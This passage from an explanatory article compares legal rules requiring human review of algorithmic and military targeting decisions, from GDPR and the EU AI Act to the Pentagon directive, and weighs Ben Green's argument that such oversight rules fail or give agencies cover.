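The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, updated in 2023, requires that autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". American diplomats said at United Nations talks in 2018 that "appropriate" is a flexible term because no single level of judgment suits every situation. For example, a ship's defences may have to fire at an incoming missile before a human could react. But such a flexible standard is also difficult to breach. The directive covers weapons, so its relevance to Maven is less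 clear, because Maven proposes targets and people then decide whether to fire.

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons at the United Nations in Geneva since 2014. In 2023, they asked a group of experts to draft elements of a possible agreement and report to a conference in 2026. The group works by consensus, so one country can block a result. The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, called for a binding treaty by 2026, but as of early December none is in force. The talks mainly concern weapons that select and attack targets without further human intervention. A treaty on those weapons might not cover Lavender or Maven, because a person approves each target.

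### How the rules compare with the four needs

| Rule | Information | Authority | Attention | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR Article 22, as regulators interpret it | All relevant data | Power and competence to change the decision | More than a symbolic part | No minimum |
| EU AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | The system's limits and the meaning of its output | Power to override the output or stop the system | Awareness of automation bias | No minimum |
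| British act and guidance | Input data and other relevant factors | Authority and competence to disagree | Active review, not routine approval | No minimum |
| Colorado's rules, to rebut the presumption | Substantial information besides the output | Authority to conduct an independent review | Evidence of an independent analysis | The time reasonably necessary |
| Additional Protocol I | Everything feasible to verify the target | A duty to call off an attack on a civilian target | "Constant care" to spare civilians | Whatever is feasible |
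| Pentagon directive | Displays that trained operators can understand | Clear procedures for switching functions on and off | "Appropriate" human judgment | No minimum |

Lawmakers have addressed the reviewer's authority most clearly, probably because an organisation can grant it in writing. It is harder to ensure by law that reviewers can use that authority without harming their careers. Colorado at least accepts earlier decisions that went against the software as evidence, which gives employers a reason to tolerate disagreement.

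The law does least to ensure that reviewers have enough time. A court could find that a rushed review was not meaningful, but the person affected would first need to know the reviewer's workload.

Of the things a reviewer needs, attention may be the hardest to secure by law. Uber's clear instructions to watch the road did not keep the operator in Tempe attentive. None of the rules in the table sets a minimum share of errors that a reviewer must catch, or requires an organisation to measure the share its reviewers do catch.

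### Ben Green's case against human oversight rules

Ben Green, who studies government algorithms at the University of Michigan, doubts that better wording can solve this. Of the 41 policies Green surveyed, some restrict decisions that a machine makes alone, some leave the final decision to a human's discretion, and others require meaningful human involvement. Green argues that all three approaches depend on people judging when an algorithm is wrong and correcting it, which research suggests they cannot do reliably.

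Green's second objection is that the rules can cause harm as well as fail to prevent it. If an agency can answer every worry about an algorithm by pointing to a human reviewer, it can adopt a flawed algorithm that it would otherwise have to defend. Having a reviewer also makes it easier for the agency and the software's developer to avoid responsibility. The DWP offers this kind of reassurance when it promises that real people make the final call, since the promise doesn't indicate how often those people catch a mistake.

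Green would require an agency to justify using an algorithm for the decision and to present evidence that its proposed form of human oversight works. The public or its representatives would then have to review and approve the plan before the agency could go ahead.

This would have raised the right issue in Robodebt, because the department would have had to compare some averaged debts with people's payslips to get approval. But an approving body's review can be nominal too. Officials misled both Cabinet and the Ombudsman's office about Robodebt. Anyone who approves an algorithm needs reliable information and enough time, as does a clerk reviewing a single file.

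Other researchers accept much of Green's evidence but would rather strengthen human review. In *Humans-around-the-loop*, Banks (2026) agrees that human review is unreliable and argues that its quality depends largely on relationships among the people who shape a system and those it affects. Crick cites similar work by Johann Laux, who holds that the reviewer's institution, with its incentives and resources, determines whether oversight is real. On this view, many of the failures Green describes come from how organisations treat their reviewers, which they could improve.

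Rebecca Crootof and colleagues point out that humans have roles besides correcting errors, such as slowing a process down or justifying a decision. A driver accused of fraud may also have an interest in being heard by a person, even if interviews do not lower the overall error rate. If an agency removed every reviewer who failed a test of error detection, people could lose these benefits.

Green is more convincing about the burden of proof. Better training and relationships may well help, but an agency that relies on them to protect people should first show that its reviewers catch errors. It would also have to renew that evidence, because reviewers' attention can decline after approval.

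A strict version of Green's proposal could also block useful systems. People working without software make mistakes and have biases too, and advice from the fair AI removed one such bias in the Commission's experiment. A system should therefore be compared with the process it would replace. An agency with imperfect reviewers could still have a good case for a system if it showed that the reviewers and software together made fewer serious errors than officials had made before.
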